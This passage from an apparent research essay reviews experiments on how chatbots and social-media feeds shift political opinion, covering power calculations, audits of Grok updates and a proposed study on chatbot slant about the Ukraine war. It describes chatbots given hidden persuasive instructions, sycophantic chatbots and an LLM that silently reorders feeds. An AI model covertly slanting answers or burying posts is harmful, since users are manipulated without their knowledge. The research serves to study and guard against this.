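In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) tested the closest social-media counterpart to a chatbot changing people's opinions of another country. They built a copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included real videos by influencers who present China favourably, some included videos from Chinese state media, and the rest contained only unrelated videos. Four-fifths of participants could skip videos, as on TikTok, and the others had to watch what they were given.

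The influencers' videos raised favourability towards China by 0.21 points on a four-point scale when people could skip them and by 0.17 when they couldn't, or about 7 and 6 points on a 0–100 scale. State media lowered favourability by about 3 points on the 0–100 scale in both groups, but chance could explain the fall in the group that couldn't skip, which was smaller.

The most persuasive influencer videos showed things like modern cities, electric cars and high-speed trains. Many of the least persuasive state media videos criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power. The least persuasive of all showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road, which is a good reason not to read much into the estimates for single videos. The researchers can't separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, labelling a chatbot as Chinese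 made no detectable difference, which suggests that the message may matter more. If so, a chatbot could improve a country's image more by describing its railways than by defending its foreign policy.

Participants answered immediately after watching, and nobody has tested whether the effect lasts. The videos made no difference to how many people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

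The experiment also tested the videos rather than TikTok's recommender, because the researchers chose what appeared in each feed. They found that even pro-China influencers appear relatively rarely on the real app. The result therefore isn't evidence that TikTok has made Americans as a whole more favourable to China.

### What a small effect can hide

The Meta studies found no significant effect on affective polarisation, but Cunningham (2023) points out that this rules out only effects larger than about 0.03 SD. The hidden argument about a basic income moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, which counted as a small effect. The two effects may therefore be almost the same size, even though only one was reported as an effect. However, the outcomes differ, and hostility between parties is probably harder to change than an opinion of a basic income.

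Cunningham also argues that social media could have large effects on society even though the effects in these trials were small. The experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, without changing what the participant's friends and family saw. They also took place after Facebook had cut back partisan material. Allowing for these differences, Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments measured. Twenty times 0.03 SD is 0.6 SD, more than half of the 1.1 SD by which affective polarisation rose in the United States over 40 years.

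By this argument, the effect could be large, but other evidence makes that less likely. American polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries saw no similar increase. The eight-week chatbot experiment has the same limits as the Meta trials, because it was short and altered the chatbot for one person at a time. Anyone who scales up its result to allow for these limits should also check national trends for signs of the larger effect.

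Trials that treat individuals also miss changes in what people write. If a recommender promotes angry posts, politicians and journalists may write angrier ones, which people in the comparison group will see too. The equivalent for chatbots would be the websites described earlier, which propagandists fill with text for chatbots to find.

A company can also change its system during a study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although the algorithmic feed was their point of comparison. They had found 41% less untrustworthy content in that feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy news fell by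 about 24% as a share of the news people viewed in this period. If the emergency changes caused that fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's advantage would have been

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.41}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.22$$

or 22%, about half of what Guess and colleagues found. This is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the experiment. The results on attitudes are probably safer, since participants answered those questions about six weeks in on average, within days of the election.

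Chatbot companies also replace models and edit system prompts without warning. Velez and colleagues reduced this problem by running their own platform, where they controlled the instructions and features.

### Will chatbots bring opinions together?

Some writers expect chatbots to reverse what social media did to public opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams calls LLMs "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). On this view, social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to opinions that established media had kept out, and less by spreading false news. Chatbots would have the opposite effect because they tend to repeat what experts believe.

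The journalist Dylan Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that companies train their models on very similar collections of text, so the models give much the same picture of reality, often even to users who don't want to hear it. Matthews calls such media "converging," in contrast with media that give people access to more varied accounts of the world.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect. An earlier analysis had shown that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. Burn-Murdoch used survey data to create simulated users, had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots, and concluded that every chatbot nudged people away from the extremes.

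James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, objected in UnHerd (2026) that no people had taken part in Burn-Murdoch's analysis. Burn-Murdoch had calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's position, a weighting that the persuasion research did not justify. This assumption almost guarantees the result. Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 and the chatbot's position is 50. The users move to 18 and 82, so the gap shrinks by a fifth however weak the chatbot's arguments are. The analysis is still useful as an audit because it shows that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than many people's opinions.

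Experiments on real people give the idea some support. Chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. But the policy conversations in DeliberationBench did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

### A shared view that could be wrong

Others worry about who controls this convergence. According to a summary by StartupNiti, Andrew Sorota and Josh Hendler argued in MIT Technology Review in May 2026 that AI is becoming the main way people form political beliefs, which gives developers influence over what the public thinks. Earlier sections described evidence for this, including xAI's changes to Grok and the traces of Chinese state media in Western models' training data.

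These two camps largely agree about what chatbots do. If many people get their facts from a few similar models, their opinions may converge, and whether that is good depends on whether the facts are accurate. Williams compares chatbots to the expert "intelligence bureaus" that the writer Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens. But according to the Ukrainian website Hvylya, the companies that built the chatbots were pursuing profit, not Lippmann's ideal. American television in the 1960s also gave most viewers a common picture of events, and it relied heavily on officials who misled the public about the Vietnam War.

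If chatbots bring opinions within a country closer together, they could also push opinions in different countries further apart. Chinese and American models disagree about Taiwan, and models' answers about the war in Ukraine vary with the language used. If each population moves towards its own chatbots' account, Americans could agree more with one another about Taiwan and less with people in China. Matthews's argument is strongest where the evidence is clear and developers have no reason to interfere, and often neither is true of territorial disputes.

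A different worry is that chatbots will separate people from one another. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes developers' plans for models that learn each user's tastes and values and tailor information to them, which could leave each person in their own bubble. Rosen-Birch makes a related point about sycophancy. The experiments described earlier suggest that ordinary chatbots are not agreeable enough to harden most people's views in a short conversation, but personalised ones might be.

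*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint, is more sceptical than any of these. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits and seldom change how they understand politics. The Facebook results fit that prediction better than the X results do.

### When chatbots and feeds mix

The distinction between chatbots and feeds is becoming less clear because chatbots now operate inside feeds. On X, people publicly ask Grok whether a post is true. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* discusses this habit as a possible exception to the fear that AI will destroy shared facts. Unlike with a private answer, people who didn't ask the question can see Grok's reply and dispute it, although the typical audience is small.

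LLMs also help write many posts. Writing assistants can shift their users' opinions, as earlier sections described, and the resulting posts reach readers who have never used the assistant. A reader who sees a hundred people make the same point about a ceasefire may take this as a hundred independent judgements, but the number could be closer to one if they all used the same assistant.

People also repost chatbots' answers, and feed algorithms will tend to favour the surprising ones. If a chatbot gives an outrageous answer about a war once in a thousand replies, and users share mostly those answers, people who know the chatbot only from their feeds will get a very misleading idea of it. Accurate answers may spread more by word of mouth. The heaviest news consumers are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, and they may tell friends what they learn, much as Katz and Lazarsfeld's opinion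 leaders did.

An LLM can influence a feed without writing any of the posts. The extension built by Piccardi and colleagues took about three seconds to read and reorder a feed when someone first opened it, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers wanted to reduce hostility and had everyone's consent, but a platform's owner could use the same method to bury posts that criticise a war. Every post in the feed would still come from a real person, and an audit of the platform's chatbot would not detect the reordering.

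## Which experiments could detect a shift in public opinion?

The experiment most likely to detect a shift is one that randomly assigns thousands of people to chatbots that give different answers and surveys them for months. Polls alone can't measure the effect of chatbots, which is the difference between current opinion and what opinion would have been if chatbots had answered differently or had never existed. Nobody can observe those alternatives, so every study needs a comparison group to stand in for one of them.

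Researchers can test what would happen if chatbots answered differently by giving some people an altered chatbot and others an ordinary one. Because both groups use a chatbot, this can't show how chatbots as a whole have changed opinion. Comparing chatbot users with people who have stopped using them comes closer. But people who have stopped still remember earlier answers, talk to friends who use chatbots, and read articles that journalists wrote with an LLM's help, so no experiment on individuals can recreate a country without chatbots.

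It also matters what people would use instead of a chatbot. Someone who wonders why a war began, for example, would probably search the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people in Britain who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Running the same comparison but measuring attitudes would show whether chatbots shift opinion more than the web searches they replace.

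### Why polls miss small shifts

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people finds that half of them support sending weapons to a country at war, and a month later a pollster asks 1,000 different people. Even if nobody has changed their mind, the two results will differ by chance. The typical size of that difference, its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

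or 2.2 percentage points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 4.4 percentage points. Two such polls would still miss a true change of exactly 4.4 points half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the change would have to be about 6.3 points.

The earlier estimate was that chatbots with a shared slant on the war in Iran would shift opinion by 0.15 points on a 0–100 scale. Two polls would need about 436,000 people each to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Even then, a slight change in who agrees to answer polls could produce a larger difference than the chatbots did.

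### How many people does an experiment need?

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it to 80%. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. The table applies the formula to three effects from the eight-week field experiment: the open conversation, the social media pilot and the hidden argument.

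| Effect (SD) | People per group | With good baseline questions | If only a tenth of the group is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 23 | 12,100 |
| 0.17 | 543 | 103 | 54,300 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,600 | 1.36 million |

Baseline questions reduce the sample an experiment needs, because people's earlier opinions account for most of the variation in their final answers. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is *ρ*, the sample can shrink to 1 − *ρ*² of the size needed without baseline questions. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9, so the sample can be 19% as large.

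Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each participant's view of a basic income, and their estimate had a standard error of 0.018 SD. Multiplying that by 2.8 (1.96 plus 0.84) gives a detectable effect of about 0.05 SD. Without the earlier measurements, the standard error would have been about 0.04 with groups of the same size, and the smallest detectable effect about 0.11 SD. Using the earlier measurements therefore improved precision about as much as making the sample four or five times as large.

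The hidden argument's effect was still too small for the experiment to detect reliably. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of the same size would miss it about half the time in a two-sided test. The original study had 2,566 people finish, and a repeat would need about 5,600 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Low exposure is an even bigger problem. If only a tenth of a group gets a slanted answer, the average effect is a tenth as large, and the sample has to be a hundred times larger to detect it. Researchers can't leave the unexposed people out of the analysis, because the altered chatbot may have affected who discussed the subject. They can pay people to raise the subject, as Velez and colleagues did in the social media pilot, but this makes the conversations less natural.

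A better solution is to switch on the altered instructions only when a user first asks about the subject. Until then everyone has the same chatbot, so the people who ask are comparable across the groups, and researchers can analyse them alone. If a quarter of users ask, the experiment needs only a quarter as many users as it would if the analysis included everyone.

### Altering the chatbot for weeks or months

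Long experiments with altered chatbots show most clearly how different answers would affect people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,400 Americans used a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or none. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks, and 84% completed all of them. The researchers guaranteed exposure by supplying a list of personal problems to discuss. Velez and colleagues let people choose their own topics, which was closer to ordinary life but gave them much less control over exposure.

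People may trust an unfamiliar research chatbot less than the one they use every day. To narrow this gap, Velez and colleagues invited participants to bring a summary of their instructions and preferences from their usual chatbot. Before the persuasion began, participants' average trust in the new platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, so some of the gap may close within weeks.

Like the feed experiments, this design can't show what would happen if a company altered the chatbot for a whole country. Newspapers might then report the change and make people wary.

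### Paying people to stop or start

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. About half had to stop for two weeks and the rest for one day. Both groups had accepted the same terms, which made them more alike than if the comparison group had given up nothing. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group fully complied. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD in the two-week group compared with the one-day group.

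The researchers didn't ask about politics. If they had, the 500 people who finished would have been enough to detect a shift of about 0.25 SD, or 0.11 SD with excellent baseline questions. Even the smaller shift is nearly 3 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, which is probably far more than two weeks without a chatbot would change anyone's view of a war. The participants also had to be willing to give up chatbots for $40 a week, which excludes people who depend on them for work.

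Researchers can instead pay for people to start using a chatbot, as in the Benin trial described earlier. This works best where few people already use one. Zhao and colleagues point out that it will become harder as the number of non-users shrinks, while researchers will still be able to ask people to stop. Neither approach shows which answers caused a change, so researchers also need to record what the chatbot told people about the subject.

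### Launches, bans and outages

Sometimes many people gain or lose access to a chatbot at once, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The most obvious case is ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments on Reddit became more ideologically polarised afterwards. But other political events could also have contributed, since the US midterms had taken place three weeks before the launch and a congressional committee recommended criminal charges against Donald Trump less than three weeks after it. The researchers tested for such influences by repeating the analysis with false launch dates. They also caution that they measured what people posted, which can change even if their beliefs don't.

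Repeating the analysis at false dates, often called placebo dates, is a useful check on any such study. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared the change at ChatGPT's launch with the changes at 66 other dates. The change at launch fell within the range of the others, so it was not evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

A national chatbot ban lets researchers compare people in that country with people elsewhere. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with others in Austria and France. Italian developers who listed an organisation on their profiles were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of the block, but soon recovered. Italians'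 use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose.

A ban that people can evade within days is unlikely to reveal much about opinion. Comparing countries also requires more data, because each poll adds sampling error. With polls of 1,000 people in Italy and France before and after the ban, the two countries' changes would have to differ by at least 6.2 percentage points to be statistically significant.

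Outages are even less useful. Participants in the field experiment had about eight conversations a week, and 0.7% of these concerned the war in Iran. At that rate, a day without chatbots would prevent about one conversation about the war for every 125 users.

A gradual launch is more promising if people don't choose when they get access. Someone may start using a chatbot because a new job or a war has given them more questions, and the job or war could also change their opinions. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reduces this problem by using 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account gained the feature on a date they hadn't chosen. The researchers studied web searches, but surveys of these households before and after the change could have measured political views.

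### Model updates and continuous audits

An update can change a chatbot's answers for millions of people overnight. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations about abortion. On a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion position and 5 is neutral, Grok 3's answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3's averages for them were between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives. The overall average did not show this change when the analysis counted refusals as neutral. Surveys of the same liberal and conservative Grok users in both months could have tested whether the liberals' views moved relative to the conservatives'.

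Companies do not always announce such changes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several revisions of one Grok system prompt within a single week. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Grok's website gave inconsistent answers to a question about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and their scores for endorsing it ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later the scores were between 70 and 75, with no documented new version. Answers through xAI's interface for programmers had not changed, so an auditor who used only that interface would have missed the shift.

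Auditors therefore need to test the product people actually use, at least twice a day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the 2026 midterms, chatbots' judgements differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Without the second run, the researchers couldn't have told drift from ordinary randomness. After 25 days, the Gemini and Claude models' judgements of presidential actions had shifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points on the study's scale, which was still less than their differences from other models on a single day.

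*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) suggests comparing a long-running audit with election polls. However, chatbots that search the web respond to the same news as the public. If an army captures a city, chatbots' answers and voters' opinions may both become more pessimistic about the war without either influencing the other.

National polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of a chatbot update. Suppose a tenth of adults use the updated chatbot, a quarter of those users ask it about the war, and each of their opinions shifts by 3 points. The national average would move by 0.075 points, but two polls of 1,000 people can reliably detect only changes of about 3 points or more. A much better design would survey the same users of that chatbot before and after the update and compare them with users of other chatbots.

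### Slant in different languages

Chupilkin compared chatbots' answers in different languages with surveys and government policy. These comparisons can't isolate a chatbot's influence on public opinion, because a country's politics shape both that opinion and the text that models learn from.

Researchers could run a stronger test by recruiting people fluent in both Russian and Ukrainian and randomly assigning the language in which they ask a chatbot about the war. Everyone should answer the survey in the same language, because a question's wording can have different associations in each. Some participants could also read a translation of the chatbot's answer from the other language, which would separate the effect of the answer's content from the effect of the language. The results might not apply to people who speak only one of the languages.

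### Donated conversations

Chat histories are a more reliable record of what people discuss with chatbots than surveys, which depend on memory. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories, using the right of access in European data-protection law, and donate them. The histories contain 138,231 conversations since December 2022. Most took place before the donors knew that researchers would read them, so the study can't have affected what they said in those conversations.

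The researchers surveyed the donors only once, so they couldn't measure changes in opinion. A larger study could survey donors every month and check whether their opinions moved towards the chatbot's answers. Of the designs here, it would best measure how often people ask about a war and how often the answers lean one way. But even heavy users have few relevant conversations. If 0.7% of the donated conversations concerned a particular war, there would be about 970, or roughly three per person over almost two years.

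Self-selection would also make the results hard to interpret. Someone who asks a chatbot for arguments against military aid may already be turning against it, and the answer may only put their doubts into words. Adjusting for age, party and earlier opinions would help, but not with differences that nobody measured. An unannounced update to the chatbot would help more, because researchers could compare people who asked the same question shortly before and shortly after it.

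### Guessing, dropping out and talking to friends

People who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. To guard against this, *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) told participants that they were contributing diverse opinions to help train AI, and left the study's real purpose out of the initial description. In a long study, researchers can also hide the important question among many others.

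Walter's disguised follow-up on Ukraine, described earlier, went further by making the second survey look like someone else's work. Walter doesn't seem to have lost many participants to the disguise. About 70% returned after a month, compared with 66% after five weeks in the immigration experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. The disguise works only if researchers can contact the same people through a panel such as Prolific without revealing their own identity. It also can't correct for a real change in opinion caused by the first survey making people think about the war.

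Dropout biases results most when it differs between groups. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. About one in seven finishers in the two-week group might therefore have quit if they had been in the one-day group. In the worst case, those people all have the highest scores on the outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, this would raise the group's average by about 0.25 SD, more than twice the measured effect on loneliness. The true bias is probably much smaller, and the researchers got similar results after adjusting for who dropped out. But detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would require nearly equal dropout, as in the field experiment.

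Participants may also influence one another. If someone with a slanted chatbot persuades a neighbour in the comparison group, the gap between the groups shrinks even though the chatbot has had more influence. Researchers can avoid some of this by randomising whole towns, but people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each additional person adds less information. If 2% of the variation in opinion is between towns and researchers survey 100 people in each, the required sample grows by a factor of

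$$1 + (100 - 1) \times 0.02 = 2.98$$

It is cheaper to randomise individuals and also survey a friend of each participant. Any difference in opinion between the two groups' friends would be evidence that opinions had spread.

News affects all the groups in a randomised experiment, so it can't create a false difference between them, but it can change the size of the effect. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics took up a larger share of AI conversations, inside and outside the United States, when the result of the 2024 presidential election came in. Americans' conversations also became more emotionally polarised. An experiment in a quiet month could therefore underestimate how much a slanted chatbot would shift opinion in the first week of a war.

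### A possible study of views on the war in Ukraine

The following study would test how people's opinions on one subject would differ if their chatbot gave different answers or if they had no chatbot. Researchers would recruit 8,000 American adults to use a chatbot with web search for about eight months and randomly divide them into four groups of 2,000. All the chatbots would behave identically until a user first asked about the war.

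| Group | What the chatbot does with questions about the war |
|---|---|
| More aid | Gives accurate answers that emphasise reasons to help Ukraine more |
| Less aid | Gives accurate answers that emphasise reasons to help Ukraine less |
| Ordinary | Answers as it normally would |
| Links only | Gives no answer, only links to a range of news articles |

Comparing the more-aid and less-aid groups would show how much the content of a chatbot's answers affects people's views. Because the two chatbots push in opposite directions, the gap between their groups should be about twice the effect of either one. Comparing the ordinary and links-only groups would show whether a chatbot's usual answers move people away from the views they would form by reading the news. The links-only group only approximates a world without chatbots, but it removes the chatbot's answers on this one subject without asking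 anyone to stop using it.

The main outcome would be average support, from 0 to 100, for specific measures such as sending air-defence missiles, paying for reconstruction and keeping sanctions on Russia. Participants would also rate their agreement with some of Chupilkin's paired statements, for example on whether NATO's expansion or Russia's foreign policy bears substantial responsibility for the war. They would be asked how warmly they feel towards each country and whether they would give part of a bonus to a real aid charity. They would also answer a question about an unrelated subject, such as daylight saving time. If the groups came to differ on that too, the cause would probably be something other than the answers about the war.

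| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | Everyone uses the ordinary chatbot and answers three surveys that include the war among many subjects |
| Weeks 7–32 | The altered instructions begin with each person's first question about the war, and surveys continue every month |
| Week 33 | Final survey, after which every chatbot returns to normal |
| Week 37 | Disguised follow-up survey |
| Week 38 | Full explanation to participants |

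If a quarter of users asked about the war and 80% of those finished, each group would have 400 people to analyse. With a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, the study could detect a gap of about 0.12 SD, or 3 points on a scale with an SD of 25. In the field experiment, a hidden aside shifted the answers of the people it reached by about 0.07 SD, so two chatbots with effects of that size in opposite directions would produce a gap of about 0.14 SD. The study would be just large enough to detect this fairly weak influence. Recruitment would be hard, because finding 8,000 active users at the field experiment's rate would take more than 12 million emails.

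The researchers should say in advance what would count against an effect. One suitable rule is that the 95% interval for the gap between the more-aid and less-aid groups lies entirely below 3 points. If the true gap were zero, the study would have about an 80% chance of producing that result. Using the earlier assumptions that half of adults use chatbots and a quarter of those ask about the war, switching every chatbot from one slant to the other would then move national opinion by less than

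$$0.5 \times 0.25 \times 3 \approx 0.4 \text{ points}$$

apart from any effect that spread between people. A merely non-significant result would not be enough, since a small or badly run study can produce one even if chatbots have a large effect.

The researchers would also have to show that the chatbots' answers differed in slant. Raters from both sides of the debate could read a sample of answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them and judge which way each answer leaned. If they couldn't tell the versions apart, a null result would show only that the slant was too weak. The study would also have to use real people throughout, because simulated participants' opinions shifted far too easily in the climate research described earlier.

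### Consent and debriefing

Researchers studying hidden influence can't tell participants everything at the start without spoiling the result. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on what subject or how. In the British survey experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told people on the consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and debriefed them after the final questions. For the study of Ukraine, researchers could use the form to tell participants that they can leave at any time without losing what they have earned, and that the chatbot may give one-sided answers on some political subjects, though this warning might make them warier.

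Debriefing is harder after a six-month experiment than after a ten-minute one, because participants may have repeated the chatbot's arguments to friends or acted on them by donating money. The researchers could show each person which of their conversations used altered instructions and what the answers left out, then let them withdraw their data. They should also survey people again afterwards to find out whether the explanation worked. Corrections worked well in the experiments on conspiracy theories, but participants received them within minutes.

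Another problem is that people agree to the disguised follow-up without knowing that it belongs to a study they have already joined. Researchers could explain in the original consent form that later surveys may not be identifiable as part of the study. For long studies, Mitchell and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which lets people review and change what they have agreed to as the research goes on. This would suit a study of a war, since someone might be happy to take part in March but not after a relative joins the fighting. Researchers should exclude people with close family in Ukraine or Russia from the start, and agree on conditions for stopping early, such as the United States entering the war.

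Conversations also contain private information. In the field experiment, researchers could read transcripts on a dashboard, and automatic alerts let them respond to unsafe exchanges. That access might help someone in danger, but it also means strangers could read questions about illness or debt. Karnam and colleagues didn't collect the file containing donors' names and contact details, and will delete the conversations within three years of finishing the project. Even so, people tell chatbots about spouses and colleagues who never agreed to take part. A study of opinion could avoid keeping most of this information by using software to delete conversations that aren't about the war.

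### Access to company data

Chatbot companies could run much better studies than outsiders can. They know which version of the chatbot each user had and how often the user asked about a subject, and they can release a new version to randomly chosen users first. As Mitchell and colleagues note, private companies own most of the long-term records of how people use chatbots.

Outside researchers could study shifts in opinion without seeing anyone's chats. For users who had agreed to take part, a company could supply the version each person had, the dates of any changes, and a count of questions about the war. An independent body could match these records to survey answers without showing the answers to the company. If the company had assigned the versions at random, the study would have the strengths of an experiment while covering ordinary use of a familiar product.

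The 2020 election studies with Meta show that such cooperation is valuable but risky. The company had too much control over the agenda and made emergency changes to its feed during the research. A better agreement would let outside researchers choose the questions, require the company to record every change to the chatbot, and guarantee publication whatever the result.

Companies should not, however, slant answers for millions of people to get a more precise estimate. In the field experiment, the hidden instruction moved answers to a yes-or-no question by an estimated 1 percentage point, though that figure was not statistically significant on its own. The same effect on 10 million users would change 100,000 answers and, if the subject were a candidate, possibly some votes. A few thousand informed volunteers would be enough to detect an effect that size among people who ask about the subject,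 but too few to change the result of most elections.
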